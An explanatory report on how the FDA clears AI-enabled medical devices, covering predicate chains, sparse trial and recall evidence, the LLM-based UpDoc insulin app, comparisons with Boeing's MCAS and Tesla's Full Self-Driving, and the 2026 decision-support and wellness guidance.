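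*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers 168 devices from 2024. Of these, 159 had gone through 510(k), and the researchers could identify a main predicate for 155. A few devices shared a predicate, so there were 141 different predicates. The study counted a predicate as AI if it was on the FDA's AI list, which 91 (64.5%) were and 50 were not. The share of non-AI predicates had therefore hardly changed since the 2023 study.

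The sample was probably incomplete, because Almarie and colleagues took their devices from the FDA's list in May 2025. Kim, who used a later version of the list, counts 235 devices for the same year.

Half of the predicates had been on the market for 2.2 years or less when the new device arrived, and the oldest dated from 2006. At that pace a five-step chain takes about 11 years, which is close to the 12 years and four steps between Quantra and WRDensity. In 2018 the FDA said it planned to publish a list of devices whose predicates were more than ten years old. According to Kim, critics replied that a newer predicate does not necessarily make a device safer. For AI the list would also miss most of the problem, because the immediate predicate can be a year old (WRDensity's was eight months) while the chain behind it goes back decades.

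Almarie and colleagues also found that only 14 of the 141 predicates served more than one device, and took this as a sign that chains turn over quickly. But they counted reuse only within 2024, so a predicate that one company cited in 2023 and another in 2024 would appear to have served only one device.

They looked back just one step, so their data can show how often AI devices rest on non-AI ones but not how far a product's function drifts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced full chains of predicates by hand for 98 AI programs that the FDA had cleared for detecting, diagnosing or triaging disease in medical images. They left out 200 image-management programs, the group to which WRDensity belongs.

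They found no mismatch for 73 of the 98 programs. All 67 triage programs traced back to one product, Viz.AI, and all six detection-only programs traced back to RapidScreen RS-2000. The other 25 programs help with diagnosis and traced back to either QuantX, for breast lesions, or OsteoDetect, for bone fractures.

Several of the equivalence claims in this group look strange. Transpara, which finds breast cancer on mammograms, cited the fracture detector as its predicate. Eight of the 17 breast programs in the group then claimed equivalence to Transpara. A program for collapsed lungs cited another fracture detector, BoneView. EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound images, cited a program that examines breast lesions on ultrasound.

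Youssef and colleagues call this a significant deviation in clinical function and treat OsteoDetect's category as legally limited to fractures. That reading seems too narrow, since the FDA's regulation for the category also covers lesions and other disease-specific findings. A breast program fits the regulation as written, and the researchers accept that such claims may satisfy the FDA's definition of equivalence.

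Their objection is stronger as a point about evidence. OsteoDetect's record with fractures doesn't show whether Transpara finds tumors. The comparison gives Transpara a legal category and testing rules, but nearly everything the FDA knows about its accuracy has to come from tests of Transpara itself.

In intensive care the changes seem smaller. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) found 27 AI devices for intensive care on the US market, 24 of them cleared through 510(k). Most differed from their predicates in modest ways, such as a new model, an extra source of data or the exclusion of children. Three of the 24 had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image. One of these, BriefCase, checks chest X-rays for badly placed breathing tubes.

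BriefCase is a kind of triage program because it flags images for attention, but Youssef and colleagues found no mismatches among triage programs. The two studies probably define "function" differently. A program for breathing tubes matches one for another emergency if the function is to flag urgent images, but the two have little in common if the function is to recognize a particular problem. Counts of mismatched predicates depend on which definition is used, so the 3 of 24 in intensive care and the results for radiology are hard to compare.

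### Whether the cleared devices are worse

Drift in function is a reason for more testing, but none of this shows that patients have received worse devices. A poor device could come from a short chain of equivalence claims as easily as from a long one. The direct evidence on device quality comes from trials and recalls, and there is little of it from either source.

A 2026 study of 1,357 AI devices could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the trial. It found three devices that researchers had evaluated on patient-centered outcomes. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for 13 of their 98 devices, and only two of those studies were prospective randomized trials.

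Like the 2024 survey of disclosed trials, these counts leave out tests on stored images, so they can't show that the devices are inaccurate. They also miss unregistered trials. But for nearly all of the devices, nobody has publicly demonstrated that patients do better when doctors use the device.

Even the accuracy figures are often missing from public summaries. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that a device correctly leaves alone) for 49 of their 168 devices. Some of the gaps don't matter, because neither measure makes sense for a program that sharpens an image or outlines an organ. Youssef and colleagues' sample is stronger evidence, since it contained only programs that look for disease. For 56 of the 98, they found no description of how the makers had established the correct answers for the test cases, which a reader needs in order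 to interpret a sensitivity of 90%.

The most detailed work on recalls is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. It covered 950 devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which is roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general, according to the letter.

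A high share of early recalls could mean that premarket review missed faults that surfaced as soon as hospitals began using the devices. It could also be because many of the devices were new. By Kim's count, the FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024, so many of the 950 had been on sale for only a year or two. Any recall of a device on sale for only a year is necessarily an early one. To remove this effect, researchers would have to compare AI and non-AI devices over the same number of months after clearance.

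The total is just as hard to interpret by itself. In the United States, a recall can be a software update that fixes a bug, so the 182 recalls were not necessarily product withdrawals. Recalls of AI devices also don't always involve the AI. In the 2023 study, Muehlematter and colleagues judged that only a few recalls might have affected the AI components.

Recalls can also undercount problems, because somebody has to notice a fault first. When a program fails to flag a cancer and the radiologist misses it too, the case looks like an ordinary human error. A device used in two hospitals will produce fewer complaints than one used in two thousand, even if it is worse. There is a hint of this in the research letter, where publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, but the companies probably also have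 more users and more staff to track complaints. Software that the FDA never reviewed as a device, such as Epic's widely used sepsis model, doesn't appear in these counts.

Most of the recalled devices had no clinical trial, but so few AI devices have had trials that this would be true even if trials made no difference to recalls. Measuring the difference would require comparing the recall rate of devices with trials to that of similar devices without them, and the 34 devices linked to trials are hardly enough for that comparison.

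Comparing routes to market is difficult for a different reason. In Almarie and colleagues' data, the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo. If De Novo devices later had fewer recalls, the longer review might be the reason, but so might differences between the devices. Only nine AI devices took the De Novo route in 2024, and they took it because they did something new, so they would also differ from the other 159 in risk and use.

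Researchers could learn more by testing the products directly. For example, the density programs all read mammograms, so an independent laboratory could run the surviving versions on the same images with the same panel of radiologists. That would show whether accuracy rose or fell from Quantra to WRDensity. Readers can't tell from the public summaries, because most of the makers in the chain published no figures and the other two used different cases.

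## What companies tell regulators and what they tell customers

On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared an app called UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. Six months later its maker, a California startup of the same name, announced that it had clearance for the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models". A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of text and can produce and respond to language. Neither of the two documents the FDA has published about the app contains the words "artificial intelligence" or "language model".

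Whiterabbit.ai wrote "deep learning" in its public comparison with an older density program, but someone who looked up UpDoc in the FDA's records would have no reason to ask about an AI model.

### What UpDoc told the FDA

People who take insulin for type 2 diabetes often need several dose changes before their blood sugar settles. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive and a primary care doctor at Stanford, explained that each change normally waits for an appointment, which may be three months away, so getting blood sugar under control can take more than a year.

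With UpDoc, the doctor first enters a plan that sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or talking. The software applies the doctor's rules and gives the patient the amount of the next dose.

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose" under regulation 868.1890, titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". A lung-function regulation is an odd fit for an insulin app, but the classification didn't start with UpDoc. Its predicate, Hygieia's d-Nav System, also calculates insulin doses and has the same classification. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the FDA also classifies other dosing software under this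 regulation, including a program for treating burns.

Regulation 868.1890 puts calculators in Class II and refers to "performance standards". Unlike the regulation that covers MammoSightAI, it has no detailed list of required tests.

The two published documents give different accounts of how UpDoc differs from d-Nav. In the comparison table of FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the only difference is the list of supported insulins. Much of that difference is because one list uses brand names and the other uses generic names (Lantus, for example, is a brand of insulin glargine).

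UpDoc wrote the longer summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. In it, the company named three "key differences" from d-Nav. UpDoc takes account of symptoms, collects data through conversation, and can tell patients to eat something sweet, call their doctor or get urgent help. The company's table also lists "keypad, chat, or voice" for UpDoc and only a keypad for d-Nav. Some dosing limits also differ. UpDoc can raise a dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, while d-Nav can do so at most weekly. Doctors can override UpDoc's default limit of 20% on any one dose change.

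UpDoc prominently disclosed the conversational feature to the FDA. The summary calls the part that talks to patients the "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and lists a separate "Clinical Service", but it does not explain what either one runs on. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance asks makers to disclose AI, but it isn't binding.

UpDoc submitted the kind of evidence one would expect for a calculator: software documentation, cybersecurity tests, and user studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA wrote "Not applicable" under clinical studies. It held the software documentation to its requirements for a "major level of concern", because a wrong insulin dose can injure someone. Neither document gives the number of people in the user studies or how often the app recorded a spoken reading correctly.

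The lack of a trial is less worrying if the app calculates doses with fixed arithmetic, because checking the arithmetic is a better test than giving the app to a few dozen patients.

### The authorized changes

The FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc make certain future changes without a new submission. The agency's summary announces six categories of change and then lists five, the same number as in UpDoc's own summary:

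- default values and definitions, including the maximum dose a doctor can set and what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar
- references to new insulins
- more dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
- changes to the app's appearance and languages, with Spanish and Mandarin as examples
- new ways of entering data

After any of these changes, the dosing logic must still be "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly. UpDoc's description of the third category suggests a smaller change than the FDA's does. The company called it an "expansion of existing dosing workflow options within the cleared dosing logic", while the FDA called it the "addition of insulin-dosing features".

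Replacing the language model is not on the list. If the supplier retires the model, UpDoc has to judge whether the replacement could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, file a new 510(k). Adding Mandarin could be nearly as large a change. A translator can check written instructions, but if patients can also report symptoms in Mandarin, the model has to understand a language that the original user studies may not have included.

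### Whether the cleared and announced products are the same

UpDoc did not give a 510(k) number in its press release of June 25, 2026 (UpDoc, 2026). Innolitics, writing the same day, could not tell whether the company meant the December clearance or a newer one that the FDA had not yet posted.

It was almost certainly the December clearance. A week later, HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) identified it as K253281. So did two law firms, in McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. In May 2026, *Updoc, Inc*, the company's page in a private database of 510(k)s, listed only that clearance.

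UpDoc's product probably included a language model from the start, too. *Augmenting clinical care with AI*, published by UpDoc, advertised a "Multi-LLM Conversational Interface" in 2024, more than a year before the FDA received the submission. According to Innolitics, the trade press reported that year that the company used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The "Conversation Service" in the FDA's documents therefore most likely contains the language models, although the public record doesn't identify a model or version.

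The announced platform is broader than the cleared device, however.

| | FDA documents | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Drug dose calculator | "Agentic clinical AI platform" |
| Conversation | Voice and chat as ways to enter data and receive instructions | Patient-facing large language models |
| Tasks | Insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes | Adjusting medications, facilitating lab orders, coordinating with care teams |
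| Clinical evidence | No clinical testing | "Follows a landmark clinical trial" |

Some of the extra tasks may not need clearance, because Congress has excluded certain record-keeping software from the definition of a device. But a hospital could not tell from the release which tasks the FDA had examined. *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, by Oxeon, one of UpDoc's investors, adds to the confusion by listing follow-up lab tests and notes in the patient's record under the heading "What the FDA actually cleared", though neither is in the indications for use.

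Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that in a randomized trial at Stanford, 81% of patients using the conversational system had their blood sugar under control after two months, against about 25% with ordinary care. The difference is large, but the trial had only 32 patients. He also said it tested an earlier research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time". The trial ended in December 2022, and UpDoc was founded three months later, according to DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). HLTH nevertheless reported that the trial had supported the clearance, which seems inconsistent with the clearance summary's statement that "No clinical testing was performed."

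Vakili also told Healthcare Innovation that the approach "works in any chronic disease setting". That is harmless as a remark about the future, but it would become evidence of a new intended use if UpDoc's sales staff offered the cleared app for heart failure. The company seems to treat heart failure as a separate product. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, reported that a federal health research agency would pay UpDoc up to $9.2 million to build an autonomous heart-failure agent, for which the company would seek FDA authorization.

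### Fixed rules and a free conversation

The argument for equivalence is that the language model never determines the dose. As in d-Nav, the doctor sets the rules and a fixed program applies them. Steptoe credits the clearance to "keeping the model away from the decisions". DHInsights reports that another law firm, Nixon Law Group, takes a similar view and sees separating the conversation from the dosing engine as a design other developers could follow.

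The UpDoc app also has safeguards that d-Nav lacks. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. If the concern is whether the calculator receives correct readings, it applies to d-Nav too, because people mistype numbers. On this view, UpDoc raises no different question of safety, and the 510(k) route was correct.

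The same design also supports the opposing argument. Innolitics considers the product narrow and well controlled, but still sees the main risk as whether the model will "extract and route the right facts". If the model passes the wrong number to a fixed rule, the rule won't protect the patient.

Suppose a doctor's rule is to raise the dose by 10% when the average of the last three morning readings is above 130. A patient on 20 units has readings of 120, 115 and 125, which average 120, so the dose should stay the same. If the app hears "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes about 132 and the dose goes up to 22 units. Every line of the dosing program has worked perfectly. (The rule is invented, but 130 is the top of the example target range in UpDoc's summary.)

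The default 20% limit would keep any single error small, and the app may read numbers back for the patient to confirm. A connected glucose meter avoids the problem altogether. Symptoms are harder, because no meter measures them. UpDoc told the FDA that its software "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms" and only logs whether they are present. That description is easy to accept if the patient fills in a checklist. But if she says she felt a bit wobbly before breakfast, some part of the system has to decide whether that counts as a symptom of low blood sugar. If it decides that it doesn't, the lock doesn't engage. The model may also have to tell the patient the dose in conversation, where it could say "twenty" instead of "twelve" and sound just as fluent.

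User studies would catch some of these errors, but probably not rare ones. The FDA guidance that UpDoc followed suggests at least 15 people per group of users. If 15 patients each made 10 spoken entries, and the app got 1 entry in 1,000 wrong, the chance of seeing no errors would be 86%. With 10,000 patients making one entry a day, the same rate would produce about 10 wrong entries daily.

In August 2026, eight months after clearing UpDoc, the FDA itself described this difficulty in a discussion paper. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's warning that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, because there are too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample. The inputs to UpDoc's conversation are unbounded, unlike those to its dosing program.

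The equivalence claim seems sound for the dosing program but unproven, at least in public, for the conversation. That doesn't necessarily mean UpDoc should have gone through De Novo. A fairly simple study could have settled most of the matter by having the same patients report the same readings and symptoms by keypad and by voice, then counting the wrong entries for each. The FDA may have seen a comparison like this in the confidential submission. If so, including the result would make the public summary much more useful.

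Later products can also now cite UpDoc as a predicate. Steptoe expects each one to give the model "a little more of the decision", a gradual shift like the one in the breast-density chain.

None of this is evidence that UpDoc misled the FDA. UpDoc named the conversational interface as a key difference, and the FDA reviewed the software documents at its strictest level. On the public record, it looks more like the FDA stretched an old category. But people who rely on public documents were left uninformed. The FDA says its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is meant to let patients and health workers "clearly identify when medical devices use AI technologies", and they could not do that from UpDoc's summary.

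### How often marketing and clearance disagree

The best-known attempt to count such gaps predates the current generation of language models. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Enabled Software in and as Medical Devices* (Clark et al., 2023) compared the public 510(k) summaries of 119 devices with their makers' marketing. The FDA cleared the devices between November 2021 and March 2022.

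The marketing matched the clearance summary for 96 of the 119 devices (80.7%). Another 15 (12.6%) were discrepant, because the maker marketed the device as AI but the clearance summary did not describe it that way. The researchers classed the remaining 8 (6.7%) as contentious.

UpDoc would probably count as discrepant by this method, and it illustrates the limits of the 12.6% figure. A company whose summary omits AI may have fully disclosed it to the FDA in its confidential submission, or it may sell ordinary software and call it AI because hospitals like the word. In the second case, the description given to the regulator was the honest one. Few or none of the 15 might involve AI that the FDA never knew about. The figure is also too old to use as an estimate for products sold in 2026.

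### Boeing's reasons for a name

Internal records are needed to show why a company chose its words, because a mismatch between documents can't. Investigators obtained such records in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The software was conventional flight-control code with no AI, but Boeing also had to choose whether to present a function as new or as part of an existing system.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Earlier 737s already had a system called Speed Trim that moved the stabilizer automatically in other circumstances.

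In June 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS, a new function on the 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) quotes the minutes in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. If Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new, the employees wrote, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They proposed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim and keep calling it MCAS inside the company. A Boeing employee who represented the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within the company agreed.

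Boeing was selling the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required it.

The description was defensible on its own, since both functions moved the same part of the tail and an engineer could reasonably have classified one as part of the other. Without the minutes, an outsider could not have known that the effect on certification was part of the reason for it. The minutes are much stronger evidence of intent than anything public about UpDoc.

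The criminal case against Boeing concerned a later and more serious failure to tell the FAA group that decides on pilot training about a change to MCAS. In 2016 the company expanded the system so that it could operate at low speeds and move the stabilizer much further. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot learned of the change and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the FAA group, which left MCAS out of its report. Airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too.

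MCAS then responded to faulty sensor readings by pushing down the noses of two planes, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

In a January 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The agreement also says that other Boeing employees had told the FAA engineers who judge airworthiness about the expanded MCAS. The chief technical pilot was the only person charged, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A federal judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request, after the government and the company made a new agreement.

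Boeing employees chose a modest label for MCAS partly to limit review, and the company later admitted that two other employees had withheld facts from the FAA's training group, the officials for whom the label mattered most. Other parts of the FAA had the information, so the records don't support the broader claim that Boeing hid MCAS from the agency.

### Tesla's two descriptions of Full Self-Driving

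Boeing made misleading statements to a regulator. Tesla described its product more modestly to the regulator than to customers, and the trouble came from what it told customers.

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human has to keep watching the road. At Level 3 and above, the system does the driving while it is switched on. California's rules on testing autonomous vehicles apply from Level 3. They require a company to get a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and to report collisions and any time a human had to take over.

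In late 2020, Tesla began letting selected customers try a version of its Full Self-Driving software on city streets. In letters that the legal-records site PlainSite published in 2021, Tesla's lawyers answered the DMV's questions about the software's status by saying that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving was an autonomous system. They wrote that the city-streets feature was Level 2 and would still be Level 2 at its final release, a description that put it outside the testing rules.

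Tesla gave customers a different impression. Its website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In January 2021 Elon Musk told investors he was highly confident that the cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. When DMV officials asked about such predictions in March, a Tesla engineer conceded, according to the agency's notes, that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality".

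The lawyers' answer accurately described what the software could do at the time, since a driver who stopped watching the road would have been in danger. But SAE assigns a level by what a feature is designed to become, so a prototype meant to drive by itself counts as automated even while a human supervises the tests. The correct level therefore depended on Tesla's plan for the finished product. The lawyers and the chief executive made opposite statements about that plan within weeks of each other, so either the customers or the DMV heard about a product that Tesla did not intend to build.

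The DMV told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering whether the testing rules should apply, but in July 2022 it accused the company of deceptive advertising instead. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled consumers. The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the DMV put the penalty on hold to give the company time to change its marketing.

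Tesla had already renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. In February 2026 the DMV announced that these changes were enough and that it would not suspend Tesla's licenses. Tesla sued the same month to overturn the finding of false advertising. The changes brought Tesla's marketing closer to what its lawyers had told the DMV in 2020, and they did not affect the Level 2 classification.

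## Software that is said not to be a medical device

Tesla kept its software outside California's testing rules by describing it as something the rules did not cover. A medical software company can avoid regulatory review in the same way by deciding, without notifying anyone, that its product is not a medical device.

Congress made it easier to claim that software is not a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The act added section 520(o) to the device law, which excludes five categories of software function from the definition of a device. They cover hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, patient records, the transfer and display of medical data, and some clinical decision support (software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care). The exclusions apply to functions rather than whole products, so a single program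 can contain both device and non-device functions.

### The four criteria

Decision support software is excluded from the definition of a medical device only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E). The examples below come from the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and its transcript of a public briefing that March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). A product in the middle column meets the criterion in its row but would still have to meet the other three.

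| The function must | Meets the criterion | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a lab test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system | Reads a radiologist's written report of low bone density and lists follow-up options | Examines a picture of a skin lesion to tell whether it is malignant |
| 2. Display, analyze or print medical information | Flags low potassium in a patient's lab results when a doctor prescribes digoxin | Drafts a diagnosis using information that cannot be traced to accepted sources |
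| 3. Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatment options for a patient with atrial fibrillation | Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient with diabetes |
| 4. Enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the practice guidelines | Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without explaining which facts influenced the list |

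The first two criteria concern the data that the software uses. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and software that analyzes such a pattern is a device. The FDA concedes a continuum between the two. It counts five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, but non-device software can use a lung patient's average number of steps per day.

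These two criteria do not depend on how complicated the software is. A simple program that counts white blood cells on a digital slide is a device because it analyzes an image, while a language model that reads a patient's entire chart may not be one because the chart is text.

The third criterion limits who can use the software and what it can output. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their families is a device, so UpDoc could not have used this exclusion for its insulin app. For professionals, the FDA accepts software that gives a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

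The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what a doctor can realistically check. The FDA recommends that makers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and point out missing or unexpected patient data. It also considers whether the doctor has time to check. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have to act quickly, which the agency calls automation bias. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the criterion even if its maker explains it well.

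In the mammogram example, the maker had trained its algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and had given doctors a summary of its performance. The software still counted as a device because the maker had not adequately disclosed the inputs, the details of the test data or the variables behind each recommendation. If the maker added that information to the labeling and the screen, the same algorithm could stop being a device. None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy. The law relies on the doctor to notice a bad recommendation, much as the FDA's 1987 draft policy relied on "competent human intervention".

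Congress allowed the health secretary to bring an excluded software function back under device law by finding, after notice and a period for comment, that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Functions that meet the legal criteria for Class III do not qualify for the exclusion.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, interpreted these criteria strictly. The agency considered software a device if it gave a doctor a risk score for a particular disease, or one specific answer instead of a list. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate health committee argued that some of these conditions had no basis in the statute and were holding back useful products.

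The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a small correction on January 29. The agency still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives a single specific output. But it now exercises enforcement discretion when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

The guidance uses pairs of examples to show the limits of the policy. The FDA does not intend to oversee a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the agency does intend to oversee it as a device. The policy also covers software that estimates, for planning purposes, the chance of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but not software that uses near real-time measurements to make a prediction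 that guides an immediate escalation of care.

The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", and its examples use the phrase loosely. One is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, though doctors can often choose among several reasonable antibiotics for an infection. Another proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes the patient's preferences into account, and a plan that depends on preferences can hardly be the only appropriate one. In practice the FDA seems to ask whether it is reasonable for the software to show one answer. That test is much easier to pass, and the maker decides whether its software passes.

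The updated FDA guidance includes an example for radiologists. Its policy covers software that drafts a report summary from a radiologist's written findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, as long as the radiologist reviews, revises and finalizes it. The policy does not apply if the software also analyzes the image. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the researcher William Lotter expected little effect on traditional radiology AI, since image analysis is still regulated, but named report summaries as one use that could change. *FDA Publishes Guidance on AI and Clinical Support Software*, from the College of American Pathologists, similarly suggests that generative AI might face less enforcement if it gives single recommendations without analyzing images.

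A radiologist who has just looked at the scan is well placed to catch a mistake in such a draft, but the mistakes can be small. If the radiologist dictates a 7-millimeter lung nodule and the model's draft treats it as 5 millimeters, the paragraph would read equally well. Under widely used guidelines, though, the patient could get no routine follow-up instead of a scan within a year.

The FDA's stated reason for the changes was as much economic as medical. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said in a video that the two new documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The decision-support guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker might describe, but it is not organized around AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) is therefore not quite right that neither document specifically mentions AI.

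Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls them a significant shift. Sheppard Mullin's assessment also covers the wellness policy and the FDA's withdrawal, on January 7, of a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The change is large for a company with a single-answer product, because the FDA used to call the product a device that needed authorization and now promises not to enforce that requirement.

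Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, agree that the FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software. But they object that the agency made more than minor changes without asking for public comment, and they wonder whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly, and under enforcement discretion the FDA will not check them beforehand.

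They also find it unclear how far ahead a program must predict to avoid review. FDA staff gave a partial answer at the March briefing. They said a warning about harm in the next 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion, because that depends on whether the doctor has time to consider the basis for the recommendation. The principle is sensible, but each maker still has to estimate how much time doctors have.

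The agency could have reinterpreted the third criterion so that single answers met it. Gonzalez and Newberger note that developers get the same result from enforcement discretion, except that the FDA can withdraw it if it needs to. The drawback is that these products are legally devices, but their makers have none of the obligations that come with devices. A maker need not list its product with the FDA, so the agency cannot reliably tell how many products rely on the policy.

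### Wellness products

On the same day, the FDA widened its policy for products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Software with that purpose and no connection to disease is outside the definition of a device. For other low-risk wellness products, the FDA says in its *General Wellness* guidance (2026) that it does not intend to examine whether they are devices.

Whether software is treated as a medical device depends heavily on how the company words its claims. A company can sell an app to "manage stress" without it being treated as a medical device, but not an app to treat an anxiety disorder. It can also claim that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".

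The main change concerns wearable sensors. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP presented the feature as a wellness tool, but the agency wrote that blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension". Under the new policy, a product that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation can count as a wellness product if it does not pierce the skin, makes no medical claims, does not guide treatment and does not replace an authorized device. If it displays values like those doctors use, the maker must have validated them.

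One of the FDA's examples is a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. A product that estimates glucose with tiny needles does not qualify, even though its maker warns people with diabetes not to use it, because the needles penetrate the skin.

Gonzalez and Newberger think the change may make competition fairer. They write that Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold watches with unregulated heart-rate monitors. In their experience, when smaller and more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products, the agency told them the products were medical devices, which put them at a disadvantage for having asked.

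The new rules are awkward to apply, however. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns of ambiguities that may make the guidance difficult to implement. Suppose a wristband measures a blood pressure of 155 over 95. The app can show the number and suggest that seeing a health professional may be helpful, but it can't call the reading abnormal, compare it with a clinical threshold or mention high blood pressure. Users who know what 155 means are no worse off, but those who don't know, and are most likely to benefit from a warning, get only a vague one.

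Accuracy is a bigger concern. Under the guidance, the FDA accepts the manufacturer's own testing as validation and doesn't ask for the results. A band that reads 20 points too low would reassure people who need treatment, and the FDA might learn of the error only from complaints. The agency adds that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective, but buyers are unlikely to read that disclaimer.

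### Whether a language model can stay within the criteria

An LLM that answers doctors' questions in text easily meets the first criterion. The fourth is harder to meet because even the model's developers cannot fully explain how it arrived at an answer. At the March briefing, FDA staff said that software with an LLM may qualify if it can "sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations, but they did not name a product that had done this.

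*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a 2026 paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, contends that doctors cannot inspect the real basis for a generative model's answer, which is a long series of probabilities for the next piece of text. If a doctor asks for an explanation, the model generates more text in the same way, and that text may have little to do with how it got the answer. Citations don't solve the problem, since a model can invent a source or cite a real one that does not support the claim.

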